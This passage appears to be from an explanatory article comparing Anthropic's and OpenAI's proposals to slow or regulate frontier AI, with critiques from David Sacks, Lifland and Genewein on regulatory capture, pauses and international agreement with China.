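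The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far AI could surpass human intelligence and requiring companies to prove their safeguards before each new step. Neither plan would ban agents. Amodei's waiting period would keep a new model out of one kind of work, AI research, where agents might speed up progress most. OpenAI's proposal would limit how intelligent AI systems become but leave companies free to compete over how much they let those systems do.

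David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out small ones. He argued that large companies could easily absorb the fixed costs. He has a point, since a $10 million audit is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and all the revenue of one that earns $10 million. A law could exempt small models, but people can download some of them and remove their safeguards. A rule may still reduce harm even if a company wants it for selfish reasons.

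Amodei still thinks stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In September he had written that slowing down enough to gain even one or two years for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would probably take many years. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China they are serious, and then negotiate. If China refused to slow down, he would want them to resume as slowly as they could without losing.

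Genewein and colleagues think international agreement may be unrealistic, since countries have rarely managed to set up central global rules. If they are right, and Lifland is right about how long it would take to make AI safer, a slowdown in the United States alone would leave much of the danger in place. If Amodei is right that a year or two would be enough, the United States could use its lead to make AI safer before China caught up.
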